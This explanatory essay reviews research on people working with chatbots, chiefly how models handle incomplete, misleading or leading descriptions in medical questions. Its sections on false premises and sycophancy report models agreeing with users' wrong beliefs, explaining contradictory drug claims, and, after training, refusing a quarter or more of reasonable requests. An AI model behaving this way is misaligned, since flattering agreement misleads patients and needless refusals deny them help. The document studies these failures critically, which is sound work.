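In an earlier experiment by researchers at the AI developer Anthropic and their collaborators, people and a model did better together than either did alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) studied how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, a problem called scalable oversight. Participants answered hard questions with help from a chatbot that was often wrong. Some questions came from MMLU. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to consult, too little time to read them in full.

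On the MMLU questions, people alone scored 57%, the model scored 66% with the best method the researchers tried, and the two together scored 75%. On the stories, the scores were 49%, 67% and 77%. The interaction gap was about minus 10 points on both, even though participants had to put the MMLU questions to the model themselves.

These participants worked much harder than most chatbot users do. MMLU conversations averaged almost 11 turns. Participants asked for separate facts before they asked for an answer, asked about each option as a true-or-false question, and restarted the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. On the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

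The experiment had only five people on each type of question. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group because those two had scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model. The researchers wanted to study people who knew less than the model, but removing the strongest participants made it harder to observe cases where the model failed to help. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which could have taught them when to trust the model, but their accuracy rose by less than a percentage point from the first half of the work to the second.

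*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed these data and suggested that the pair's advantage could have come partly from a simple policy of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. On the MMLU questions, people were less often right when they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. Harder questions may also lead to longer conversations, so this pattern does not prove that cross-examination was useless. But the simple policy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, which becomes less common as models improve.

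Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people, using questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, that few laypeople would know how to answer. Each person got four questions with two options each, and the model's direct answer was right on three of them. The researchers gave participants the questioning techniques that had seemed to work in the Anthropic experiment. Participants scored 55% before they consulted the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its direct answer every time. In a second experiment, 106 paid freelancers read the model's answer and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. They averaged 73% to 74%, no better than the model's 75%.

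*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), a more optimistic reanalysis of *ChatBench*, concludes that people with GPT-4o outperform GPT-4o alone, whose accuracy it gives as 71%. That figure matches the letter-only score. On the fairer free-text test, GPT-4o alone averages about 87%, weighted by the number of questions in each subject, which is higher than the roughly 78% its users reached.

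People using Llama scored between 69% and 73%, depending on whether they had attempted the question first, compared with about 64% for Llama alone and 61% for people alone. Simply leaving mathematics and physics to Llama and the moral questions to people would have scored about 70%, achieving much of the same advantage.

Riedl and Weidmann have firmer evidence that working with a model is partly a separate skill. How well people answered questions alone correlated only moderately with how well they answered them with a chatbot (0.34 in the main estimate). They also had language models rate users' messages for signs that the writer was considering what information the chatbot had and needed. Users with higher ratings got better replies, but users who were better at answering the questions alone did not. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings may partly measure how clearly people wrote,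 because they were based on the messages.

Reviews of many experiments suggest that people and AI working together rarely outperform the better of the two alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured effects as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

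The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. The AI scored 73% at spotting fake hotel reviews, while people scored 55% and the pair 69%. The AI also scored 73% at identifying birds in photographs, but people scored 81% and the pair 90%. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong.

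In the hotel and bird experiments, the AI already had the review or the photograph, and the person saw its verdict before making the final choice. The four-point shortfall on hotel reviews therefore came from people overruling the AI too often when it was right, or not often enough when it was wrong, rather than from input loss. A layperson with a medical complaint must also judge the AI's answer, but has to supply the facts as well.

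Most of the 106 experiments predate today's chatbots, but newer studies follow the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 effects allow the second comparison, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Results also varied widely between experiments, and excluding outliers reduced the shortfall to g = −0.20. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, so some errors may remain. Combinations did better in studies where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though these studies may have differed in other ways.

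Researchers at Google DeepMind got more accurate results by choosing whether people or an AI should answer than by relying on either alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by a language model. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual people 75.1%, and a majority vote among them 80.6%. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by how much those judgements agreed. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority vote 71.3%. Giving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

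People checking those sentences reached 91.3% accuracy when they could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict. When they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence as well, they relied on the AI too much. But as they gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and seeing the AI's conclusions made them less accurate.

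## Incomplete descriptions

The people and the AI in the Google DeepMind experiment could both read the sentence they were checking. But someone who describes a problem to a chatbot usually knows things about it that the model does not, and the right answer may depend on one of those things.

### When a fact is missing

Every description leaves something out, and most omissions are harmless. An omitted fact counts as missing only if knowing it could change the right answer for the decision at hand. This happens when at least two possible values of the fact fit everything the person has written but lead to different right answers.

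Under the Ottawa SAH Rule, a headache checklist, a single warning feature is enough to call for further investigation. If a patient reports a stiff neck, the result is the same whether she is 39 or 41, so her message can omit her age and still be complete for that decision. It does need to include how quickly the headache peaked, because the rule does not cover headaches that built up slowly.

A missing fact can also matter for one question but not for another. A doctor needs a scan to find out what caused the headache, but a patient can decide where to go without one, because no scan result would change the advice to get an urgent examination.

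*Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa et al., 2026) reports the questions that 73 skin cancer patients asked while practising surgical wound care. A researcher answered them through a voice-only assistant on a smartwatch. One patient couldn't tell which side of a non-stick dressing was which. The assistant couldn't see the dressing, but it didn't need to, because either side could face the wound. When the researchers later asked Claude Haiku 4.5 the same question, it replied that the shiny side had to face the wound.

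### Why people leave facts out

People sometimes leave out a fact because they do not know it matters. The Oxford participant who described a terrible headache had read that it came on suddenly, but had no reason to think a doctor would care and did not mention it.

Sometimes people leave out a fact because they assume the model already has it. Nobody had told the wound-care patients what the assistant could perceive, and one of them asked, "Is this the tape?", as if it could see what was in the patient's hand.

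Other facts are ones the person cannot observe. The MedQA question about the man with pain on urination includes a culture result. He could not know this result until a laboratory had grown the culture, so asking him for more detail would not reveal it.

He might also withhold something he does know. If he writes to a chatbot himself, he might not mention that he had unprotected sex on his trip because he is embarrassed or worried about who might read the conversation.

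*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of the queries to one commercial assistant lacked critical information. It attributes part of the problem to the *curse of knowledge*, the difficulty of setting aside what you know when you judge what someone else knows. This can explain the question about the tape, but not the headache message, whose writer lacked the medical knowledge to recognise the important detail.

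The question about the tape also depends on *common ground*, the information that both people in a conversation know they share. Speakers leave out what they think is already shared. A nurse at the bedside would see the tape and know what "this" meant. A nurse who couldn't see it would probably say so, but a chatbot's fluent reply can suggest that it has understood.

In the wound-care study, 67 of the 160 questions that needed a response (41.9%) depended on facts that the written procedure could not supply, most often what the wound or dressing looked like. Bali and colleagues replayed all the patients' questions to seven language models. Adding the full procedure and a clinical handout reduced the average error rate from 68% to 55%, but the procedure also made models move on to a later step more often before the patient had finished the current one. This error appeared in 35 responses that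 had not had it before and disappeared from only 7.

In the responses they wrote for comparison, the experts asked for clarification in only 4 of 171 cases. In 36 they described the object so that the patient could identify it, and in 5 they gave a condition the patient could check, such as that the dressing should cover the whole wound. Such descriptions and conditions work when the patient can see what the assistant can't. If neither can establish the missing fact, as with the urine culture, the useful reply is to explain where to get the test.

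### Missing facts or clumsy wording

A layperson's message often lacks facts and is also badly worded by an expert's standards, and either flaw could cause a wrong answer. The two are easier to separate in programming, because a computer can run the code a model writes and check the results. *StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,749 prompts for 48 problems, written by 80 students who had taken one programming course. The students saw examples of what a piece of code should do and described it in words for a model to write, with very mixed success.

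In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) used students' prompts to study whether wording or content explained models' failures to write correct code. To test wording, they replaced the students' terms for programming concepts with alternatives and had models write the code again. To test content, they listed the facts each problem required and tracked which ones students added or removed between attempts. Poor vocabulary was correlated with failure but mostly did not cause it, while the information in a prompt predicted whether it would succeed. Students who were stuck often kept making trivial edits.

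The evidence on wording is stronger than the evidence on content because the researchers changed the wording themselves. The link between content and success is a correlation, and students who included every fact may also have understood the problem better. Still, rephrasing a request after a bad answer is unlikely to help if the request lacks a necessary fact.

### Facts that arrive in pieces

A person who leaves out a fact may supply it later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can still reach the right answer when this happens. It split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. The tasks included writing code and database queries, solving elementary mathematics problems and summarising documents.

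In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it will take him to have 60. In the divided version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages mention his sister, who doesn't affect the answer, and then give the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. A model that answers before it receives the melting rate will get three hours. The right answer is five, because 8 of the 20 snowballs melt each hour, leaving 12.

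GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message, choosing whichever best fit the conversation. If the model being tested asked about something, the simulated user could reply with the relevant piece. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or no pieces remained. Laban and colleagues ran each of the 15 models ten times on each instruction.

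Scores fell by an average of 39% relative to the original score. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93% to 46% on database queries and from 92% to 71% on mathematics. The informal rewording explains little of the drop, because models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received the same pieces as a list in a single message.

The researchers also separated lost ability from lost reliability. They defined a model's *aptitude* on an instruction as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Suppose a model's average on ten problems falls from 90% to 60%. It might have lost ability, and now solve six problems every time and the other four never. Or it might have lost reliability, and still be able to solve nine but succeed on each in only six or seven runs out of ten. The results were closer to the second case, since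 aptitude fell by 16% while unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's 90th percentile fell from 82 to 71, while its 10th percentile fell from 68 to 24.

These measures make the loss of ability look small. When an answer is either right or wrong, two successes in ten runs are enough for a perfect aptitude score. A model that solved a problem every time from one message, but only twice in ten conversations, would show no loss of aptitude. But for someone who asks once, the chance of success would have fallen from 100% to 20%.

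Translation was an exception. Laban and colleagues gave two models a German document two sentences at a time, and the models' scores did not fall. A new sentence rarely changes the right translation of an earlier one, so the models had most of the information they needed at each step.

The simulated user always supplied every fact in the end. A real person who doesn't know that a fact matters may never mention it, and the experiment does not measure how often that happens.

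### When the first answer gets in the way

By the last message of these conversations, the models had all the information they needed, yet they often failed. One likely reason is that they answered too early and then built on their own mistakes. On the code and mathematics tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they made their first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Models that answered early did worse even though they had more chances and only their best attempt counted. But this comparison does not prove that waiting helped, since models may wait more often on easier problems.

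Better evidence comes from a further test in which the simulated user ended each conversation by repeating all the facts in one message, and the model tried again. GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same facts as a list at the start. The earlier conversation therefore lowered its score by about 14 points, even when the latest message contained every fact. Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation with everything they have written gathered into one message.

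Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the earlier replies more directly in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took finished conversations, replaced everything the model had written before its final answer with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged and had the model answer again. On tasks scored as right or wrong, this corrected 303 of 595 failures but made 195 of 1,329 previously correct answers wrong.

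Removing the models' earlier replies raised the average score by only 2.7 points, about a seventh of the drop caused by giving them the facts in pieces. It helped on tasks that required commands for other software but hurt on code, perhaps because earlier drafts contained useful work. Some answers may have improved only because the models got a second try. But in 40 conversations with one small model, removing the replies worked much better than rerunning the final answer with them in place.

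*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also found that removing earlier replies restored part of the lost performance on mathematics problems, so early mistakes are one of several causes. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the failures to a misunderstanding of what the user wants, and reports that performance improved when a second model first rewrote the user's messages as an explicit instruction. But the rewriting also puts the scattered facts in one place, so the improvement doesn't prove that misunderstanding caused the failures.

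### Newer models

Newer models still lose accuracy, though somewhat less. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. Li and colleagues measured a drop of 13.7 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o. Li's figures are in percentage points, so they aren't directly comparable with the 33%.

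The loss can be reduced. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, divided 750 questions that each required several linked facts. Ten models lost an average of 17% of their score without documents to search, and 11.7% with them. With documents, one model, Gemma-4-31B, lost less than one point out of 100, although its answers varied more from run to run. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that additional training recovered at least 75% of the loss.

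Handa and Azad also found that wording matters more when a system uses the person's words as a search query. With a search method that matches exact words, the informal rewording alone lowered performance by 11.7 points, even when all the pieces came in one message. A layperson who doesn't know the technical term may therefore do worse with a chatbot that searches than the student programmers' results suggest.

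More reasoning before each reply helps with some tasks more than others. In the original experiment, the two reasoning models lost about as much as the others. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a newer benchmark of long conversations, found that reasoning raised the scores of five model families by 7 to 14 points. The gains were smallest on tests of whether a model avoided acting too soon.

### Medical cases as conversations

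Researchers had already begun turning medical exam questions into conversations in which the model has to obtain the facts itself. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models in patient interaction tasks* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes CRAFT-MD, which used 2,000 cases, most of them from exam questions. One model played the patient, and another took the history and made the diagnosis.

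GPT-4 was right on 82% of cases when it received the full text and a list of possible answers. Its accuracy fell to about 49% without the list, and to 26% when it also had to question the simulated patient. So more of the drop came from removing the answer options than from adding the conversation. GPT-4 gathered the complete history in 71% of conversations, which suggests that missing facts explain only some of its errors and that others came from misusing facts it had obtained.

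*MediQ* (2024), by Li, Balachandran and colleagues, instead let the model choose when to stop asking questions. The model started with little more than the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and could either answer or ask for another fact. Simply telling models to ask questions made their answers worse. Models did better when a separate step first estimated whether they were confident enough to answer, but still not as well as when they were given the complete case.

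The patients in both tests were simulated, but *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses series of questions that real patients wrote. GPT-5's replies averaged 75.2 out of 100 on the opening questions and 59.0 on the next ones. Follow-up questions may be harder to answer than opening ones, so scattered information may not fully explain the drop.

### When the usual answer is right anyway

A person might write only that they have a runny nose and a mild sore throat, and ask what to do. Most people should rest and drink enough fluids, but someone on chemotherapy may need to call their hospital, because an infection can quickly become dangerous. The message is therefore incomplete if it doesn't say whether the person is on chemotherapy, even though a model that never asks will usually give the right advice.

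Recommending rest is right for most people who send this message but wrong for the few on chemotherapy, whereas in the dressing question the same answer was right whichever side the patient was looking at. If 2 in every 100 people who send this message are on chemotherapy, a model that always recommends rest will be right 98 times, and a model that always asks can score at most 2 points higher. A test that counts only correct answers will barely distinguish them.

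One person's outcome doesn't show whether their description was complete, because a lucky guess and a well-founded answer look the same. To find out whether a fact was missing, a researcher has to change that fact in the case, keep the message the same, and check whether the right answer changes. Even if it does, this doesn't settle whether the model should have asked about the fact, because 98 people would have to answer a question that made no difference to them.

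## Misleading descriptions

When someone on chemotherapy reports only a runny nose and a sore throat, a careful reader could notice that something is missing. A misleading description seems complete but points towards a wrong answer. Suppose a patient writes, "since my cancer is untreatable, what can I take for the pain?", but no doctor has called the cancer untreatable and the patient has inferred it from the words "stage four". A model that checks this message for missing facts will find none, because the patient has already stated, incorrectly, that the cancer can't be treated.

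Users also rarely say that something has gone wrong. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users gave no sign of a problem in 79% of the conversations that went wrong. One of the most common patterns was the "silent mismatch", in which a plausible reply serves a different goal from the user's. Because 63% of all the conversations contained only one user message, many users had no chance to object, but even in longer conversations they gave no sign of a problem in half of the failures.

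### False premises

A false premise is a mistaken assumption built into a question. Doctors often respond by correcting the assumption and answering a different question. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) searched 33,090 exchanges on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer health questions, and found 1,103 in which the clinician had redirected the question in this way. It put 100 of these questions to five models, and doctors wrote down what would count as accepting the false premise in each question.

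In an example modelled on these posts, a 67-year-old woman who took insulin had stubbed her toe. It had turned red, and she asked how to remove the splinter she thought was in it. Diabetic feet can become infected quickly, so she needed someone to examine the toe straight away. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, but then explained how to do it.

| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Went along with the mistake | Went along when given a list of the false assumptions |
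|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |

The first two columns overlap. For GPT-5 they add up to 161%, so at least 61 of its 100 replies both corrected an assumption and went along with the mistake. Doctors read ten of its replies that contained a correction, and in three the correction took up 5% of the text or less. The scoring is strict, since a reply that tells the woman to go to hospital still fails if it also describes how to remove a splinter. Sambara and colleagues suspect that a warning does little good when it appears beside the instructions the patient wanted, but they did not test what patients do with such replies.

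Models did worse on *Cancer-Myth* (2025), a set of 585 cancer questions that language models wrote and doctors checked. Each question contains a false premise, such as that an advanced cancer can't be treated or that a certain cancer always requires surgery. No model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, corrected the false premise more than 43% of the time. The researchers selected questions that were hard for models, so 43% is not an estimate of how often models correct real patients.

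### Leading questions and stated beliefs

A question can mislead by suggesting an answer, even if it asserts nothing. The Oxford participant did this by asking whether the symptoms could be related to stress. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of health questions in real chats, gives the example of asking whether a particular drug will work for a condition instead of which drug would be best. Such a question does no harm if the drug happens to suit the condition.

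*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the slant of a question matters. The researchers gave eight models summaries of clinical trials of a treatment and asked paired questions about it, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" Another model judged what each reply concluded from the trials. Replies to the paired questions reached the same conclusion 72.0% of the time. But two replies to the identical question agreed only 76.2% of the time, so the slant did not cause most of the disagreement.

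The effect was larger in conversation. Agreement was 7.7 points lower for opposite slants than for the same slant in a four-message script, compared with 3 points lower for single questions. In the script, the user cited a friend's experience, pressed the model to agree, and finally thanked it for advice it might not have given.

People also say outright what they think they have. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 complete cases written in the patient's voice. After each model listed its five most likely diagnoses, a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without reporting new symptoms. On average, the models then ranked the patient's diagnosis first in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it closely resembled the right one. In those harder conversations, the rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and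 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When patients claimed to have a disease that the researchers had made up, Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted it, but Gemma-3-27B did half the time.

Models sometimes changed their leading diagnosis simply because the patient questioned it. A patient who expressed mild doubt without naming a disease changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who named one. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the harder conversations, usually to something the patient had not suggested. Not every change made the diagnosis worse, because many cases were difficult and the first diagnosis was sometimes wrong.

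In *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), five openly available models endorsed a false claim 2.53% of the time when it was in the user's opening message and 6.99% of the time when the user made it after a correct answer, across 1.2 million trials. The second figure covers only questions the model had just answered correctly, so the two groups of questions differ somewhat. Users who said they were physicians swayed the models more than those who said they were laypeople (9.0% against 5.1% after a correct answer).

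These rates are far below those Manoranjan and colleagues reported, probably in part because the tasks differ. Ping and colleagues asked for facts that US government health websites state plainly, whereas a diagnosis usually involves some doubt. A layperson's mistaken belief is therefore likely to do the most damage when the right answer is already uncertain.

### Wrong words, stray details and tone

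A patient may call an arm "numb" when it is weak, or say "dizzy" when they feel faint. Either word can lead a doctor or a model to consider the wrong causes. Yun and colleagues came closest to testing this when they replaced technical terms with plain ones, such as "uterine carcinosarcoma" with "womb cancer". This did not significantly change how consistent the replies were. But their plain terms were accurate and the models had been given the right documents, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a patient picks the wrong word.

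True details can mislead too. HLTH (2026), a health-industry site, describes a test case about a patient who has a cough and takes enalapril, a blood-pressure drug well known for causing coughs. The cough began before the patient first took the drug, so the drug cannot have caused it, but a reader who overlooks the dates will probably think it did. A tester gave the case to 13 models in March 2026, and HLTH reports poor results. A single case cannot show how often such details mislead models.

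There is more evidence on details of style, which should not affect the answer. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) altered 208 patient messages in nine ways, such as adding typos, extra spaces, exclamation marks, or hesitant or dramatic language, or changing the patient's gender. GPT-4 and three other models of its generation then advised each patient. The researchers recorded whether the advice was to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource, and compared any changes with those that occurred when they reran the original message.

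On average, the alterations changed the advice about managing at home 7.3 percentage points more often than rerunning did. Dramatic language had the largest effect, at 12.9 points. The alterations also tended to shift the advice towards less medical care. When a clinician had judged that the patient should not manage at home, the models wrongly advised doing so 4.1 points more often on average, 5.9 with dramatic language and 1.8 with typos.

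A small model, Llama-3-8B, wrote the dramatic versions and may have changed how serious the symptoms sounded. That can't explain the effect of typos and capital letters, which a simple program inserted. In a second test, on 1,333 mostly exam-style cases, diagnostic accuracy fell by roughly 7 points whether the researchers added typos, put everything in capitals or swapped the patient's gender. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that the models were brittle in general rather than sensitive to one style.

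Newer models still give different results depending on who seems to be asking. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked three current chatbots to find studies on 20 medical questions, and changed only how the user introduced themselves. When the user claimed to be a researcher, the chatbots found 42.8% of the studies that expert reviewers had selected, compared with 36.1% when the user claimed to be a patient. The choice of chatbot mattered much more, with averages ranging from 17.3% to 63.1%.

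### Why a model repeats an error it can correct

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues found it in five commercial assistants on four kinds of task and attributed it to how developers train them, according to *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*. People who rate replies during training tend to reward the ones they like, and many like to be told they are right. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of this kind of training, adds that assuming the user is right is an easy way to seem helpful. It cites an experiment in which models became much worse at simple sums after a user stated that 1 + 1 = 956446.

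*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can go along with a false premise even when they know the facts that contradict it. The researchers used drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen (paracetamol in Britain). The models could match these names almost perfectly when asked directly. But when requests treated the two names as different drugs, along the lines of "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol", GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied all 50 times.

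A user who asks why one of two drugs is safer, when both names refer to the same drug, is assuming a difference that doesn't exist. A model can write a fluent explanation without ever saying that the drugs are the same, whereas it would have to address this if the user asked directly how the two names are related. Training to follow instructions favours the explanation, because the user asked for it.

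Chen and colleagues' next tests support this account. When they told the models that refusing was allowed, GPT-4o refused 31 times out of 50, although the instruction contained no medical information. When they also prompted it to recall the relevant facts first, it refused and gave the correct reason 47 times. The last column of the table above shows the same weakness in newer models. GPT-5 went along with the mistake in 60% of its replies, even when given a list of the patient's false assumptions.

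### Correcting, asking and answering both ways

In *Cancer-Myth*, telling models to look for false premises raised the best correction rate to 80%. But it also led the model to find false premises in 41% of 150 questions that doctors had confirmed contained none.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how common false premises are. On r/AskDocs, clinicians redirected about 3% of the questions that Sambara and colleagues searched, which is probably an underestimate because the researchers discarded some unclear cases. At that rate, 1,000 questions would include 30 with a false premise and 970 without. The model would correct 24 of the 30 but also challenge about 398 of the 970, so more than nine in ten of its challenges would be wrong. Most would be justified only if more than a third of questions had false premises. The imbalance is large, although everyday questions may cause fewer false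 alarms than the cancer questions did, and missing a false premise can do far more harm than an unnecessary challenge.

Training models to refuse illogical requests can also make them refuse reasonable ones. Chen and colleagues trained two models on 300 illogical requests about drugs. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, then refused all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs it had not seen in training. But one trained model met only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and the other only 12. The researchers consider this a successful balance, but a tool that refuses a quarter or more of reasonable requests would frustrate many patients.

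A neutral question, such as "Is that what your cancer team told you?", commits the model to less and does not accuse the patient of a mistake. The answer also helps show whether the patient heard the claim from an oncologist or guessed. Sambara and colleagues recommend that models ask more often when a premise seems doubtful, but they did not test whether this works. The wording would matter, since a question like "So it's untreatable?" invites the patient to repeat the error.

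The model can also answer under both readings, with advice on pain relief if an oncologist has said that no treatment remains, and advice to ask about treatment if nobody has. This saves the patient a message and works well when both answers are safe to read. The woman with the red toe needs only the correction, because the other answer would include instructions for removing the splinter.

### When the user is right

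People usually know their own situation better than a model does, including what they felt, when it started and what their doctor told them. Sambara and colleagues acknowledge that doubting patients can undermine their trust and autonomy, and that the clinicians who corrected patients may sometimes have been wrong. Their test does not measure how often models correct people who were right.

A woman writes, "My kidney stones are back. What can I take for the pain until Thursday?" Scans confirmed her last three stones, and this pain feels the same. Suppose that, based on her symptoms alone, a stone is 50% likely. Suppose also that 60% of people in her position say "it's the same pain as last time" when they have a stone, compared with 10% when they have something else. Her statement is then six times as likely if she has a stone, which raises the probability from 50% to 86%. If a model treats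 her statement as a mere belief, its estimate stays at 50%, and its answer may talk her out of the right diagnosis.

Experiments on sycophancy can reward models for wrongly ignoring what patients believe. Manoranjan and colleagues assigned their simulated patients wrong diagnoses to believe, so those beliefs carried no information, and a model that ignored them all would have scored perfectly on sycophancy. Real patients' beliefs are often wrong too, but their value as evidence depends on their source. A belief based on a past scan is better evidence than one based on an online forum.

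The model can accept the woman's account and still ask whether she has a fever. The question matters because she is probably right about the stone, and an infection behind a blocked kidney can be life-threatening. If she has a fever, she shouldn't wait until Thursday.

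## Why models answer when they should ask

A nurse on a telephone helpline would probably ask the woman with kidney stones whether she had a fever before discussing painkillers. Language models rarely ask such questions unless someone tells them to. When Zhang and colleagues analysed 5,000 queries to a commercial assistant, models asked for clarification on fewer than 11% of the incomplete ones. The researchers don't explain how they decided which queries were incomplete. Their benchmark, VagueBench, provides better evidence because they removed the information themselves and know exactly what is missing.

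### How often models ask

VagueBench starts with 4,930 real queries, filtered from more than 100,000, that contain everything a good answer needs. Language models labelled each query's task and important details, then rewrote the query in two ways. One version obscures the task but keeps the details, so a request to summarise an article in five bullet points becomes a request to "work on" it in five bullet points. The other removes most of the details as well. In one example, the user wants a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business dinner, at about $120 a head and preferably with a private room, but types only "Palo Alto Japanese food".

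The model being tested can answer immediately or ask a question. A simulated user has the complete request but reveals a hidden fact only when the model asks about it, and otherwise replies with something like "no particular preference". Zhang and colleagues measure how often the model's first reply is a question, how many hidden facts it recovers per question, and how well its final answer covers the complete request. The coverage score runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the answer omits something the user wanted or assumes something the user did not want.

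| Model | Asked when task was unclear | Asked when task and details were unclear | Coverage, task unclear | Coverage, both unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.47 | 0.36 |
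| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Larger models did not ask much more often. GPT-oss-120B has about 15 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as the two smallest models, but its highest rate of asking was 3.6%. The test used 250 queries of each kind, so GPT-5.4's 1.6% represents four questions. The scores for facts recovered per question are therefore weak evidence about these models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 0.80 on the vaguest queries, the best of the seven, comes from nine conversations.

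The asking rate is a strict measure, because it counts a reply that lists some restaurants and then asks about the budget as an answer, even though many users would be happy with that reply. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) counted a clarifying question anywhere in the reply. They gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, factual questions with several possible meanings, such as who played Annie, which depends on the film version. Even the models that asked most often did so in only about 5% of cases.

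It is also debatable how many VagueBench queries need a clarifying question. Two human judges thought nearly all of a sample of 100 did, but they saw the complete request beside each vague one, so they knew what was missing. Someone who saw only "Palo Alto Japanese food" might reasonably have suggested a few restaurants at different prices.

When a model guesses instead of asking, its answer may look just as reliable. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions given to research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. The reports met fewer of the user's needs, but in the two agents whose citations were checked, the sources supported the claims about as well as before. Checking the citations would therefore not reveal that a report had answered a different question from the one the user meant.

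### The reward argument

The most common explanation is the ratings that developers use in training. Suppose a rater sees the message about a terrible headache and two possible replies. One says it may be a migraine and recommends rest and painkillers. The other asks how quickly the pain reached its peak. The rater doesn't have the headache and won't see how the conversation would have continued. The first reply looks finished, while the second gives no help yet. If raters usually prefer the first kind of reply, training will make the model more likely to answer, even when a question would have led to better advice one message later.

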